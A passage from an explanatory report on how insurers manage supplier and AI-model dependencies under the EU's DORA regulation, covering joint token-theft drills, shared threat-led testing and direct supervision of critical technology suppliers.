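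Shared responsibility frameworks can supply wording for contract terms, but a connector firm with hundreds of customers won't accept a different notice period from each. Checking compliance also costs money, and violations may be discovered only after a theft. The insurer could concentrate on suppliers that hold its tokens or customer data, and let the parts dealer keep its ordinary terms.

A joint exercise tests whether the organisations can keep their promises. The connector firm could announce, as a drill, that someone has stolen its tokens. The insurer would then time how long it takes to cancel its token, obtain the connector firm's log and identify the affected drivers. The drill would test whether the firms can combine the evidence split between them, and would quickly reveal a missing phone number or two logs that share no reference number.

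Legal deadlines give firms a reason to practise, and DORA already has a framework for larger tests. Financial firms that supervisors select must undergo realistic simulated attacks, normally every three years, and several firms can share one test of a common supplier. Shared tests suit a company like Salesloft, which could never rehearse with 5,000 customers separately. Companies still have to arrange their own exercises if they want to include agents from several companies.

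The objections are mainly practical. Tests can disrupt live services, and competitors may not want to reveal their weaknesses. The Cathedral dispute shows why the parties should agree beforehand what testers may touch and how they must record it. A firm also usually needs a supplier's permission to test the supplier's systems. A tabletop discussion takes only a few hours and avoids most of these problems, but it can't prove that cancelling a token cuts off access.

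### Supervising critical suppliers under DORA

Individual insurers can't do much about an industry's dependence on a few suppliers, so DORA lets EU authorities supervise those suppliers directly. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate a technology supplier as critical after considering how much harm its failure would do, how many important firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it. One of the three then leads its supervision. The first list, from November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models.

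Supervision may still reach some models indirectly, through the cloud companies that host them. It is unlikely to reach a firm like the one that runs the repair connector, which holds tokens for thousands of claims but is too small to threaten the financial system. For the same reason, it probably would not have covered the Drift theft.

The lead authority can demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. These fines don't apply to a supplier that only rejects a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using its service. Such an order is hard to use against an important supplier, because making hundreds of insurers abandon a model at once could cause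 the disruption that supervision is meant to prevent. Suppliers also pay for their own supervision and may pass the cost on to customers.

The authorities find these dependencies partly through the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep. For a critical or important function, the register must also include subcontractors whose failure would affect the service. If the claims assistant now books repairs and sends customers' data to other companies, but the insurer still records it as a tool for sorting mail, the model provider may never appear in the register. If enough insurers do the same, the authorities will underestimate how many depend on that provider.
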